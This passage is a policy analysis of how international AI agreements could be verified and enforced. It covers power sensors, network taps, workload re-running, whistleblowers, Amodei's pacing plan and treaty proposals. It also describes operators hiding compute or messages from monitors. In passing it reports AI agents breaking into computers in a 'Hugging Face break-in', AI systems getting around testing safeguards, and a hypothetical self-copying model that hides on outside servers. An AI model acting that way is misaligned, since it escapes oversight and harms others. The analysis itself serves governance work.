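The main weakness is security. Researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken protections of this kind. In 2024 alone, researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in the relevant Intel and AMD technologies. Manufacturers generally cannot repair a hardware flaw after a chip leaves the factory, and Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. The country under inspection may also design or manufacture the chips itself, which gives it a chance to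 build in a flaw. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), on-chip metering and hardware enforcement do not yet exist at a standard that governments could rely on.

Related technology could help with Scher and Thiergart's third goal, genuine safety tests. Confidential computing lets two parties run a program they have both approved, on data that neither shows the other. One country could supply a model and the other a set of tests, and both would learn only the score. A digital fingerprint of the model's weights would confirm that the tested model is the one the country uses. AISI has tried confidential testing in a pilot with Anthropic. The UN Scientific Advisory Board doubts that current versions would withstand every state's attacks. Even a genuine score is weak evidence of whether a model is safe if the test is poor.

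### Devices outside the chips

Separate devices avoid many of these problems because engineers can design them for security alone and add them to existing data centres. Network taps record data travelling between chips or between a data centre and the outside world.

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, published a design for a tap at the boundary of a data centre. It would work as follows:

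1. The device computes a hash of everything that enters or leaves. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes but does not reveal the data.
2. The inspectors receive the hashes, and the operator keeps the data.
3. Later, the inspectors choose some of the hashes and ask for the matching data.
4. The operator sends the data to a secure facility, which checks it against the hash and against the declared work.

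The operator cannot change its account afterwards, because altered data would no longer match. The device also removes places where the operator could hide messages, such as unused fields in network traffic. Neither side has to trust the other's processors, since optical splitters let the operator see everything that goes to the inspectors.

Nobody has built the device yet. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. A state could still train a forbidden model inside the data centre, but the device should make it very hard to get the results out unnoticed. Someone would also have to guard the building against other ways out, such as a hidden cable or a person carrying a drive. Taps between individual chips would reveal more about the work the chips are doing, but Baker and colleagues think the best versions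 would require manufacturers to redesign the equipment next to the chips.

Analogue sensors measure physical signals such as electric current, and two studies from late 2026 show how much depends on what else the inspectors know. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, asked how much hidden work a perfect power meter could rule out. The energy a chip uses is roughly

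energy = declared operations × energy per operation + hidden operations × energy per operation + overhead.

Inspectors see only the total energy used, and many different workloads can produce the same total because the energy per operation depends on the number format, the voltage and even the values being multiplied. If the declared work could legitimately use anywhere from 80 to 100 units of energy, inspectors must accept any reading up to 100. If it actually used 80, the other 20 could have powered undeclared work.

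In the worst case, the meter alone could not rule out hidden work on Nvidia's A100 chips equal to 116% of the machine's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because chips handle some number formats faster than others. The limit fell to 5.9% when inspectors could re-run the declared work and the study's tightest restrictions applied. At a very large site, that is still a lot of computing. If the same margin applied to H100s, 5.9% of the peak capacity of about 220,000 chips would be enough for a 10²⁶ FLOP run in 90 days.

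Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tried to identify the type of work a chip was doing instead of the amount. He clamped a current sensor to the supply of a single Nvidia H200 chip and recorded the current for 23.4 hours while the chip ran a small language model. He then trained a detector on permitted work so that it could flag anything else. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second samples that contained training, including training disguised in five different ways. In a continuous test, it caught all 188 hidden episodes, typically within three seconds.

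This is an impressive result, but it comes from one chip and a tiny model, and the disguises did not adapt to the detector. Two earlier studies in 2026 detected ordinary training with 97% and 98% accuracy, but in one of them detection fell to 43% for a disguise that Kimpson did not test. His detector also depends on an honest recording of permitted work. If the recording leaves something out, the alarm may sound constantly, and inspectors will know something is wrong. If the operator secretly trains a model during the recording, the detector can miss later training without any sign of trouble. Inspectors would have to supervise the recording and regularly test the detector with work it should flag.

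False alarms could be an even bigger practical difficulty. The detector raised one in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One event is not enough to establish a rate, but at that rate 32,000 chips would set off about 3,600 false alarms an hour. Inspectors would have to look for patterns across many chips and treat each alarm as a reason to ask questions. For ambiguous findings, Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors first request an explanation, then investigate, and demand more intrusive checks, pauses or partial penalties only if doubts remain.

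### Re-running a sample of the work

An operator declares the model, data and code behind a result. Inspectors can test this declaration by rerunning a randomly chosen part of the computation on a secure computer and checking whether the result is the same.

Until recently, repeating a computation rarely gave exactly the same result. Chips round off after each addition, so the order in which they add numbers can slightly change the total. Inspectors have therefore tended to accept small differences. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), for example, describes a method that recomputes blocks of training or use inside a protected part of a processor and accepts any result within a set tolerance. But a tolerance leaves an operator some room to hide information or extra computation.

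Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that differences in a model's outputs between runs are mostly predictable. Standard software reproduced the outputs down to the last bit once he fixed the chip type, the software versions, the way the work was divided among chips and the number of requests processed together. He also predicted the exact outputs of several Nvidia chips on an ordinary processor. The exceptions came from a few software routines that add numbers in an unpredictable order, which operators could avoid. Recording the necessary details adds almost no overhead, and a check then passes or fails depending on whether the outputs match exactly. The experiments covered models in use and did not test training, which many agreements would restrict.

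Both sides also need somewhere to do the re-running. Baker and colleagues suggest small "trusted clusters", in which the inspecting country supplies and secures the computers and the inspected country controls everything that leaves the building. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted infrastructure of this kind "a tall order".

Inspectors would not have to repeat much of the work. If a fraction *f* of the workloads breaks the rules and inspectors check *k* of them at random, the probability of finding at least one violation is

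1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*.

If 1% of workloads are in violation and inspectors check 300 at random, the chance of finding at least one violation is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. With 100 checks, it is 63%. The total number of workloads barely affects this chance as long as it is much larger than the sample, so 300 checks give about the same chance for ten million workloads as for one hundred thousand.

These figures assume that checking a record always reveals any violation in it. If checks miss half of violations, the probability that 300 checks find one is only 78%. The figures also assume that the sample is random. An operator who knows in advance which records inspectors will choose can make sure that those records show no violations. The operator and inspectors can generate the random numbers together so that neither side can steer the choice. Missing records are unlikely to be a random selection,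 so inspectors should count each one as a failed check. Work that the operator never recorded is not in the sample, so re-running needs taps or sensors alongside it.

The chance of detection also depends on whether inspectors sample jobs or chip-hours. If a forbidden training run were one job among 100,000, checking 300 random jobs would find it only 0.3% of the time. But if that job used 10% of the data centre's chip-hours, checking 30 random chip-hours would find it about 96% of the time.

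### Staff and intelligence agencies

Large training runs involve many people. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, not including many of the people who build and maintain data centres. Under a whistleblower programme, staff could confidentially see some of what their employer had declared, meet inspectors regularly in person and receive a reward for reporting a violation. Interviews might also draw information from staff who had not intended to reveal anything, because large groups struggle to keep a false story consistent.

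The sampling formula shows roughly how the chance of a report depends on team size. If each of 287 people had an independent 1% chance of reporting a violation, the chance that at least one would do so is 94%. With a team of 20, it falls to 18%. People do not act independently, and a state would pick loyal staff and watch them closely, so Baker and colleagues call the reliability of these methods unclear. Automated AI research would weaken the methods further, since a company that needs fewer researchers also has fewer potential whistleblowers.

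Intelligence agencies could look for evidence of every kind of violation without the other side's consent. The IAEA has often learned of nuclear violations from national agencies rather than from its own work. But an agency may not want to reveal how it knows something, and other countries may suspect it of inventing evidence. Small states would have to rely on the great powers to watch each other, which those powers have good reason to do.

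### Secrecy, cost and lead time

Any method that reveals enough to catch cheating may also reveal secrets. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that even disclosing the location and capacity of data centres could expose sensitive information. Baker and colleagues reply that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. This precedent is reassuring about chip registers, but less so about checks on the computations themselves, because anyone who copies a model's weights has the model, while an inspector cannot build a missile just from having seen a base.

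Hashes and trusted clusters are meant to protect confidential information by revealing only a fingerprint of the data or the result of a check. The verification devices could contain hidden tools for spying or sabotage, so both sides would have to agree on simple, open designs and take apart random samples. That should be easier with a sensor that measures electric current than with an AI chip.

The cost of verification varies greatly by method. Whistleblower programmes are cheap. An electrical current sensor is a simple device, but the most precise version of Baker and colleagues' scheme might need one for every AI chip, or millions in total. Using one sensor per rack would be cheaper but would detect less.

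Time may be a bigger constraint than money. Scher and Thiergart judged most of the methods they reviewed to be years away from use, though they thought one secure processor for monitoring existing chips could be ready in under two years. Experts consulted by the UN Scientific Advisory Board gave estimates for hardware that would work between rival states, ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars before production at scale to totally impossible. Work in 2026 has added laboratory results and more detailed designs, but no system that two governments have tested against each other. An agreement signed soon would have to rely mainly on inspectors, cameras, staff reports and switched-off chips.

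### Distributed training and falling compute needs

Developers are getting better at training one model across many separate sites. Scher and Thiergart warn that several groups of perhaps 5,000 chips each could together carry out a training run too large for any one group, so inspectors might have to monitor fairly small data centres. Tracking chips and relying on whistleblowers would still work.

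Inspectors could also limit the connections between groups of chips. During training, chips constantly exchange large amounts of data about how to adjust the model, whereas a model that answers questions sends out only text. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast internal links and very slow external ones, which could serve customers but could not efficiently join a larger training run. They consider this one of the more promising options because it needs only small changes to existing technology, although training methods that need less communication would gradually make it less effective.

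A more fundamental objection is that the same capability needs less compute every year. If the compute needed falls threefold each year, as in the earlier illustration of compute thresholds, a model that now takes 32,000 chips 90 days to train could be trained in the same time with about 11,000 chips after one year and 3,600 after two, even if chips get no faster. Lowering the limit to keep up would bring more companies and universities under monitoring, which would make verification more intrusive and give violators more places to hide.

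Baker and colleagues accept that no agreement could keep a capability out of reach indefinitely. They think verification should cover only the most advanced development, so that governments have time to understand new capabilities and prepare defences before those capabilities spread. Rules on chip production, and perhaps on large research experiments, could extend that time but would considerably hinder legitimate work. In the threefold example, the run needs fewer than 10,000 chips after little more than a year, so an agreement that relied on satellites at signing would soon need a reliable register of individual chips.

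## Agreements to slow or limit development

Governments have to agree on a limit before inspectors can check compliance with it. The proposals range from research into how a slowdown might work to a ban on training runs larger than one-twentieth the size of GPT-4's.

### Building the option to slow down

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that AI company employees published in July, has 1,386 signatories. Its only request is for the US government to support international work on the technology and institutions that would make it possible "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It would not require anyone to stop development yet, and it names no trigger or end date. The signatories wanted to make it possible to slow development later, because no company or country would slow down alone.

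The signatories include Anthropic's Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg. Ilya Sutskever, who co-wrote OpenAI's 2023 essay on superintelligence and now runs a rival company, commented that such an effort works only if it is international, and that doing it badly could make things worse. Someone who opposes any slowdown today could still sign the statement, but Leo Gao of OpenAI went further and wrote that humanity must coordinate to slow the race in order to survive.

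The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank on innovation policy, tried to work out what the request would mean in practice. It calls the term "pacing" vague and proposes a definition. Analysts would specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed one, the government would encourage it to move chips and staff out of that research and into serving customers, building applications, making models safer or strengthening society's defences. CAISI, the American testing centre, would draft the thresholds with advice from companies and outside experts, and elected leaders would coordinate the shift. The company could resume the research once safety work had made it acceptable.

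AI might still improve much faster than it does today under such a scheme. IFP does not propose a number for the threshold or claim that current automation justifies using one. It found good evidence that companies are automating their research but limited evidence that this is speeding up AI progress overall. As of August 2026, Anthropic's own benchmarks showed a recent acceleration, but independent benchmarks from Epoch AI did not. In November, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*.

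Most of IFP's 23 recommendations are preparations that would be useful even if these risks turn out to be small. It recommends raising CAISI's budget to at least $84 million a year, about eight times what the centre was due to receive in 2026. It also wants a consortium of government, industry and philanthropy to develop verification technology, which barely 50 people worldwide work on. In one proposed contest, each team would get a small cluster of chips, sign mock agreements with the other teams, and win prizes for cheating undetected or for proving that another team had cheated. The contest would test verification methods against people who adapt to them, unlike the laboratory studies of power sensors.

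IFP warns that without better verification, pacing "could become a euphemism for pausing", because inspectors can check a data centre with confidence only when it is switched off. It also wants the United States to discuss risk guidelines and verification with China while tightening controls on the chips and chipmaking equipment that China can buy. IFP argues that a longer American lead provides time and bargaining power, but pursuing that lead might also convince China that the offer to cooperate is meant to keep it behind.

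### Amodei's plan

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Amodei argued that the slowdown itself should begin. His reasons were that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and that the Hugging Face break-in had shown what a group of misaligned agents might do. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. He thought slowing down might gain "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities.

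His plan has three steps:

- **Embedded evaluators** in every frontier company, the step that Anthropic has already begun.
- **Coordination within democracies**, with common safety standards and limits on the rate of "unchecked" AI progress.
- **Global coordination**, in which democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones as far as verification allows.

Coordination between companies could break competition law, since rivals who agree to hold back their products look much like a cartel. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, published an argument that uncertainty about antitrust law already discourages AI companies from working together on safety, and that the problem is most acute for a coordinated pause. Amodei wants an antitrust waiver, but he considers regulation of all American frontier companies more effective because it would also bind those unwilling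 to cooperate. Regulation would also largely avoid the antitrust problem, because companies would be obeying the government instead of making a deal with competitors.

The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes four levels of ambition for the global step, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. Amodei considers agreement on a full pause unlikely, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*. Short of that, he suggests a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, modelled on the SALT agreements that capped American and Soviet missiles. The New Indian Express objects that nobody can measure a rate of self-improvement the way satellites can count missiles. Inspectors inside a data centre could learn more than a satellite, but they would still need an agreed measure of the rate, and none exists.

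### A waiting period for new models

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) made the speed limit more concrete on 30 November. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), he outlined American legislation that would also give the government authority to block models it considers unsafe and require companies to meet safety thresholds before advancing further.

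The speed limit would be a waiting period. A company that trained a frontier model with significantly higher capabilities could not use it to improve future frontier models for perhaps 60 to 90 days. The ban would then lapse unless a competent agency extended it, as Ekonomist's *Yapay zekada "Hız sınırı" tartışması* reports. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day waiting period for itself.

A required wait between generations of models slows progress more when each generation takes less time to build. If a generation takes *T* days to build and work on it can begin only after a wait of *W* days, progress continues at *T*/(*T* + *W*) of its former speed.

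| Time to build one generation | Speed with a 14-day wait | Speed with a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| **Six months** | 93% | 67% |
| **One month** | 68% | 25% |
| **One week** | 33% | 7% |

The wait matters much more once the loop speeds up, which is when Amodei most wants a limit. But the effect is smaller than the table shows, because a company's staff and its older models could keep working on the next generation during the wait.

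Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, thinks the 14 days are hopelessly inadequate. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes for the sake of argument that six more generations separate the start of rapid self-improvement from a critical level of capability. Six waits of 14 days would then add 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months, close to the lower end of what Amodei hopes to gain. So the proposed law could roughly achieve Amodei's aim, but Anthropic's own 14-day version could not.

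A company could also avoid the trigger by training many slightly better models, none of them "significantly" more capable than the last. Violations would be hard to detect too. A sensor that recognises training would miss a model that helps with research, because that model is running rather than being trained. Embedded evaluators could look for violations in the company's logs. The most promising method for a foreign government may be one that IFP describes, though the technology is not ready. A trusted AI system would read the logs, report only whether the company broke the agreement, and then have its memory wiped.

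### Red lines

A red line forbids a specific capability or use without restricting other development. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched during the UN General Assembly in September 2025, asked governments to agree on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. More than 200 prominent people backed it at the launch, including ten Nobel laureates. One of the organisers was CeSIA, the French group that later criticised the Paris Call for lacking enforcement.

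The call left governments to choose the red lines. The organisers' examples included letting AI systems control nuclear weapons, using AI for mass surveillance, and building systems that copy themselves without human approval.

A government can keep AI away from its nuclear weapons by deciding to, and that ban can be permanent. A ban on self-copying systems is harder to apply, because a developer may not know that a model can copy itself until after training it. The ban would need a test, a threshold score, and a rule for what happens to a model that reaches that score by accident.

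In 2024, scientists at the Beijing dialogue proposed that AI systems should never carry out serious cyberattacks on their own. OpenAI's agents arguably did so in the Hugging Face break-in two years later, but no international body had the authority to decide whether they had crossed the proposed limit or what OpenAI should do in response.

By early December 2026 governments had not agreed on any such red lines, and the Paris Call of November contains none. Agreeing on a few narrow prohibitions by the end of the year would have been ambitious but conceivable. A system to enforce them was never likely within fifteen months because verification methods are immature.

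### A treaty with the power to halt training

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews earlier proposals and drafts a conditional treaty as a compromise between ordinary regulation and a ban. Any developer whose training run exceeded a compute threshold would face audits of its models, information security and management. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable.

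The reviewed proposals set lower compute thresholds than national laws do. Some set several thresholds, with stricter rules at each higher one. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, for example, would regulate models trained with more than 10²¹ FLOP and allow only an international consortium to build those above 10²⁴. The table includes the GPT models for comparison, using Belfield's estimates.

| Training compute (FLOP) | What would happen above it |
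|---|---|
| **10²¹** | Regulation begins (Miotti and Wasil) |
| *2 × 10²¹* | *GPT-2* |
| **10²³** | Only a joint international laboratory may build the model (Tolga Bilge) |
| **10²⁴** | Regulation begins (Robert Trager and colleagues); only an international consortium may build the model (Miotti and Wasil) |
| **10²⁵** | Regulation begins (the campaign group PauseAI) |
| *2 × 10²⁵* | *GPT-4* |
| **2.5 × 10²⁵** | Nobody may build the model (Bilge) |

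Miotti and Wasil's lowest threshold would have covered GPT-2, a 2019 model that few people would now call dangerous. Their low thresholds make more sense as a precaution against better algorithms. Miotti and Wasil would have member states review the threshold at least once a year, while other researchers think it might need revision every couple of months. Few treaties change that quickly, so member states would probably have to let a technical body set the threshold.

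The hardest part of the conditional treaty is deciding when a risk is unacceptable. AISI has said that its tests cannot certify a model as safe. The researcher Luca Righetti says that a model that fails a test of dangerous capabilities is probably safe in that respect, but passing does not necessarily make it dangerous, since a model that answers biology questions well may still be unable to help a novice build a weapon. He suggests starting with the evidence that would persuade a sceptical policymaker, such as a controlled trial in which novices attempt the task with and without AI.

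Righetti's approach requires regulators to show danger, while Miotti and Wasil want developers to show safety. With today's tests, who bears the burden of proof largely determines how restrictive the treaty would be. Auditors would rarely stop a training run if they had to prove danger, but few runs above the threshold could go ahead if developers had to prove safety.

To halt the training of new models, the institutes would also need far more power than they have. AISI, for example, could not even obtain Mythos 5.1.

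### Prohibition

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that would significantly outperform people at essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban would last until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build superintelligence safely and controllably, and strong public support for building it. The signatories ranged from Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio to Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump.

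They did not say who would judge whether a consensus existed, or how anyone would recognise a project as aimed at superintelligence before it succeeded. Common Dreams reports that Congressman Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have since proposed an American law that would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI. That law would also have to define which projects count as aimed at superintelligence, and it would bind only the United States.

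In November 2025, Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It contains a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require monitoring of those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Existing AI applications considered safe could stay in use, but nobody could train another model the size of GPT-4.

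Owners would have to move any group of more than 16 H100-equivalent chips into a monitored facility. At the chip speed assumed in the earlier calculations, 16 chips would take about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so a single small unmonitored group would pose little threat. The draft would also prohibit research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify, because better algorithms would otherwise gradually make the compute limit ineffective. To enforce this ban, governments would have to police ideas and publications as well as hardware, which many researchers would regard as censorship.

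The restrictions would have no fixed end date and would last until AI development could continue without catastrophic risk. Scher and his colleagues thought their design would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it at once, but acknowledged that the political will did not exist. It is still lacking, since the American government refuses even a modest slowdown.

### What the extra time would buy

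Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because models then could not act coherently in the world, so researchers could not have learned much from them about controlling dangerous agents. He calls current models an "almost endless gold mine" of insight into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. This is a good reply to the charge that he has merely changed his mind, but if safety researchers learn most from the most capable models, a slowdown also delays some of the models they need to study.

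However, current models may be useful enough for a year or two of safety research. IFP cites an Anthropic experiment on an open AI safety problem in which the company's models improved performance by 97%, compared with 23% for two human researchers given a similar five to seven days. The experiment covered only one project and two people, and Anthropic sells the models it tested. If the result holds more widely, the computing power that a slowdown would free could go straight into safety research.

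The benefit depends on companies making that switch. A waiting period forbids one use of a new model but does not require the company to do any safety work in the meantime. IFP's version is better in this respect because it would reward companies for moving resources into safety or defences.

Slowing development would also give people outside the AI companies time to prepare. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes Sam Altman as saying that a slower pace might be needed to give society time "to harden" against new capabilities. Software companies, for example, could use a few months to fix security flaws before hackers got a stronger model. This benefit does not depend on solving alignment, so it is the most reliable reason to want more time.

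Häggström argues that AI development should stop rather than slow down. He compares it to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour is not enough. If nobody knows how close the danger is, gaining one year could be far too little. The comparison assumes that slowing down does not help the driver see, whereas Amodei expects the extra time to make the dangers easier to see. Neither can show how much safety research it would take to make a more capable system safe.

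### Whether outsiders would gain

The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei wants any slowdown to keep China behind the United States and its allies. IFP estimates that Chinese models have historically trailed the frontier by about eight months. The size of that lead limits what the United States could gain by slowing down alone.

If American developers had an eight-month lead and halved their speed while Chinese developers maintained theirs, the Chinese would catch up after 16 months. The Americans would have made eight months' worth of progress in that time instead of 16, so the world would have gained eight months. China would catch up later if the slowdown were milder and sooner if the Americans stopped completely, but the gain would still be eight months. Amodei's extra year or two therefore requires either a longer lead or Chinese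 developers to slow down too.

This calculation may be too pessimistic, because Chinese developers learn partly from American models and would have less to copy if American developers slowed down. Mowshowitz, who wants stronger measures than Amodei, also thinks China would find it harder to push the frontier forward than to keep up with it. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he asks whether Amodei would support an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined. Amodei might well refuse, since his stated objections include the benefits of AI and his belief that developers can build it safely.

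Chip controls could lengthen the lead over China, but they would not make China want to slow down. The New Indian Express describes a model of a two-sided race by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In one of the model's four outcomes, the leader pauses and the laggard sprints to catch up. The laggard stops sprinting when it comes to believe that a catastrophe would do it more harm, and cutting its chip supply does not have the same effect. The two-party example gives a similar result, since a party stops wanting to race alone once it expects a large enough loss from doing so. By that reasoning, sharing evidence with Beijing about incidents might achieve more than another export control, but only if Beijing believed the evidence.

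Stefan Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But in *The Race to What?* (2026), he argues that Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. A small advantage in AI models does not automatically lead to military dominance, which also depends on factories, energy and allies. If a short Chinese lead would be tolerable, the United States could slow down for longer.

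The gains and losses would also be uneven within the United States. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the AI race when its chief executive proposed slowing it, and questions whether the industry should regulate itself. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, published in The American Conservative, predicts that new rules would burden newcomers and protect incumbents.

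The cost of compliance is probably the weaker part of this objection, because anyone able to pay for a frontier training run can also pay for an audit. A limit on progress is more worrying, since it could keep the leading companies ahead without their having to earn it. Amodei's plan reduces this problem a little by asking for legislation instead of a private deal, but companies would still know more than the officials who set the thresholds. Rules that applied only to the most capable models would let smaller companies catch up, and the leaders would have to accept that in exchange for a slowdown.

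### Unused computing capacity

Manufacturers can keep making chips under a cap on training compute. Critics worry that this would create a compute overhang, a stock of computing capacity that developers could use all at once when the cap ends.

Suppose governments cap training runs at 10²⁶ FLOP for three years, while the computing capacity available to the largest developer triples each year. When the cap ends, that developer could immediately train a model with 27 times as much compute as its last one. Without the cap, it would have reached that size in steps, and people would have had time to discover problems between them.

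Better algorithms make it harder to choose a cap, because models keep improving under a fixed one. If the compute needed falls threefold each year, as in the earlier example, governments could hold capabilities steady by lowering the cap at the same rate. After three years, though, the largest possible run would be 27 × 27 = 729 times the largest permitted one. A cap that limits capabilities more effectively therefore allows a larger jump in capabilities if it is lifted.

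These figures probably overstate the danger, because developers would buy fewer chips if they could not use them for larger training runs. The size of the drop depends on the proposal. IFP's proposal would move chips from research to serving customers, which would keep demand high and leave the chips available for training later. MIRI's draft would keep chips in monitored facilities, where inspectors could stop anyone from returning them to training.

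Governments could also avoid a sudden jump by raising the cap in steps, for example threefold each year, with tests after each step. This requires the agreement to end in an orderly way. If it collapsed, the whole stock would become available at once, and every member would know this in advance. An overhang therefore increases the reward for being the first to break out, so deterring cheating requires a higher chance of detection. Verification would have to improve each year for a long-lasting cap to remain as stable as it was at the start.

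### Enforcement and the risk of conflict

The gentler proposals would rely on fines, court orders or loss of market access. Under MIRI's draft, members would begin with measures such as sanctions, but as a last resort they could use cyberattacks or military force to disable a dangerous AI project, even in a state that had never joined.

Supporters can point out that force is also a risk without a treaty. A government that expected a rival to gain decisive superiority through AI might attack the rival's data centres first. Regular inspections would give that government another way to find out what the rival was doing, and an agreed procedure would let the rival respond to an accusation. A treaty probably makes war less likely between members with working inspections.

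The danger of attacking the wrong site is greater where inspectors cannot go. A low compute limit makes it worse, because the 320 or so chips needed for a 90-day run at 10²⁴ FLOP could be almost anywhere. Suppose 100 buildings look suspicious and two of them contain a forbidden cluster. If intelligence agencies flag 80% of the buildings with clusters and 5% of those without, they will flag on average 1.6 buildings with clusters and 4.9 without. If every flagged building were attacked, about three out of four attacks would hit the wrong target, possibly in a nuclear-armed state.

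A limit of 10²⁷ FLOP would make such mistakes much less likely, since very few sites could carry out a training run that large. But it would permit models trained with 50 times as much compute as GPT-4. MIRI chose a limit a thousand times lower because it considers superintelligence an extinction risk and does not know how much compute it would take to build. A government that thinks the risk is small has little reason to accept the limit or the threat of force behind it.

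## An international agency for frontier AI

Any limit on AI development needs somebody to decide whether a country has broken it. The network of AI safety institutes could not do this, because each institute works for its own government and none can enter a foreign data centre or make a foreign company hand over a model. An international agency would have its own staff and budget, and its members would grant it powers by treaty.

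### What an agency would need

Setting standards takes the least authority. Members would vote on common tests and incident definitions, and each would agree to put them into law or tell the others why it had not. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, works in roughly this way, letting countries depart from its standards if they notify it of the differences. An AI agency would also need regular access to new models, because a test that was hard last year may be trivial now. Funding is a minor problem, since AISI does comparable work with about 100 employees. The existing network can also discuss methods, but nobody can decide which result counts when the British and American institutes test the same model differently.

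Verification would require each member state to pass a law obliging its companies to admit the agency's inspectors, because a treaty binds only states. The inspectors would need chip registers, records of what the chips had computed, and the right to visit undeclared sites. National intelligence agencies can find out some of this alone, but a finding by a multinational team would be more credible than an accusation from a rival.

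The IAEA's spending gives a rough idea of the cost. It spends about €150 million a year on safeguards, its system of nuclear inspections, which cover some 1,300 facilities and other locations, or about €115,000 each. If the world's roughly 20 million frontier AI chips were housed in groups of 10,000, there would be 2,000 sites, and inspecting them at the same cost per site would take €230 million a year. If they were in groups of 1,000, it would take €2.3 billion. Even the larger sum is small compared with the hundreds of billions of dollars that frontier training may require by 2030. Finding inspectors would be harder than finding the money, because so few people work on verification.

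The agency could convene governments in an emergency at almost no expense, but only if a government that learned of a dangerous model on its territory had to tell other countries. The laws described earlier do not require this. Suppose the American institute finds that an unreleased model can copy itself onto outside servers and hide there. The United States would have, say, 24 hours to notify the agency, whose director could then summon the members within a week, with or without American consent. The developer would also have to stop using the model for research until the members met, because it might otherwise help build its successor before then.

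Some proposals also include joint research. A shared laboratory for safety research would need a moderate budget and access to other developers' models. A project that trained its own frontier models would need chips, electricity and researchers on the scale of a leading company, and an agreement on who owns the resulting models.

### The leaders' call of September 2026

On 21 September 2026, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, published a joint call for an institution with the first three of these functions. Støre compared it to the IAEA, according to News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The full text, in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), has separate demands for three groups:

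- **Companies** should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation, and give qualified evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
- **Governments and regional organisations** should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and ensure that countries in all regions have access to scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation.
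- **UN member states** should build on existing international mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses capability thresholds.

The demand on companies is the most specific, but companies cannot make testing mandatory for one another. The governments that signed could require it by law in their own countries but did not promise to. The leaders cite AI systems that got around testing safeguards and broke into real computers to justify their call. But testing before deployment would come too late for an unreleased model like the one behind the Hugging Face break-in, unless "deployment" includes use inside the company.

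The call asks UN members only to explore an international institution. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that the call is not binding, creates no agency and names no thresholds. The article also describes the institution as part of the UN framework, but the call itself does not say where the institution would sit, so a smaller group of countries could found it. "Enable verification" could mean an inspectorate or an office that lends governments the tools to inspect one another.

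The signatories did not ask for a slowdown, as The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* notes. That probably made it easier for countries that want more AI, such as Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, to sign. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, explained that his country wants the benefits of AI but that the risks cross borders.

The 22 original signatories represent the European Commission and 20 countries, because Finland's president and prime minister both signed. The countries are Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The Dutch government published the text a day later, and *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives the number of countries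 as 21, either because another country had joined by then or because Finland was counted twice. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed.

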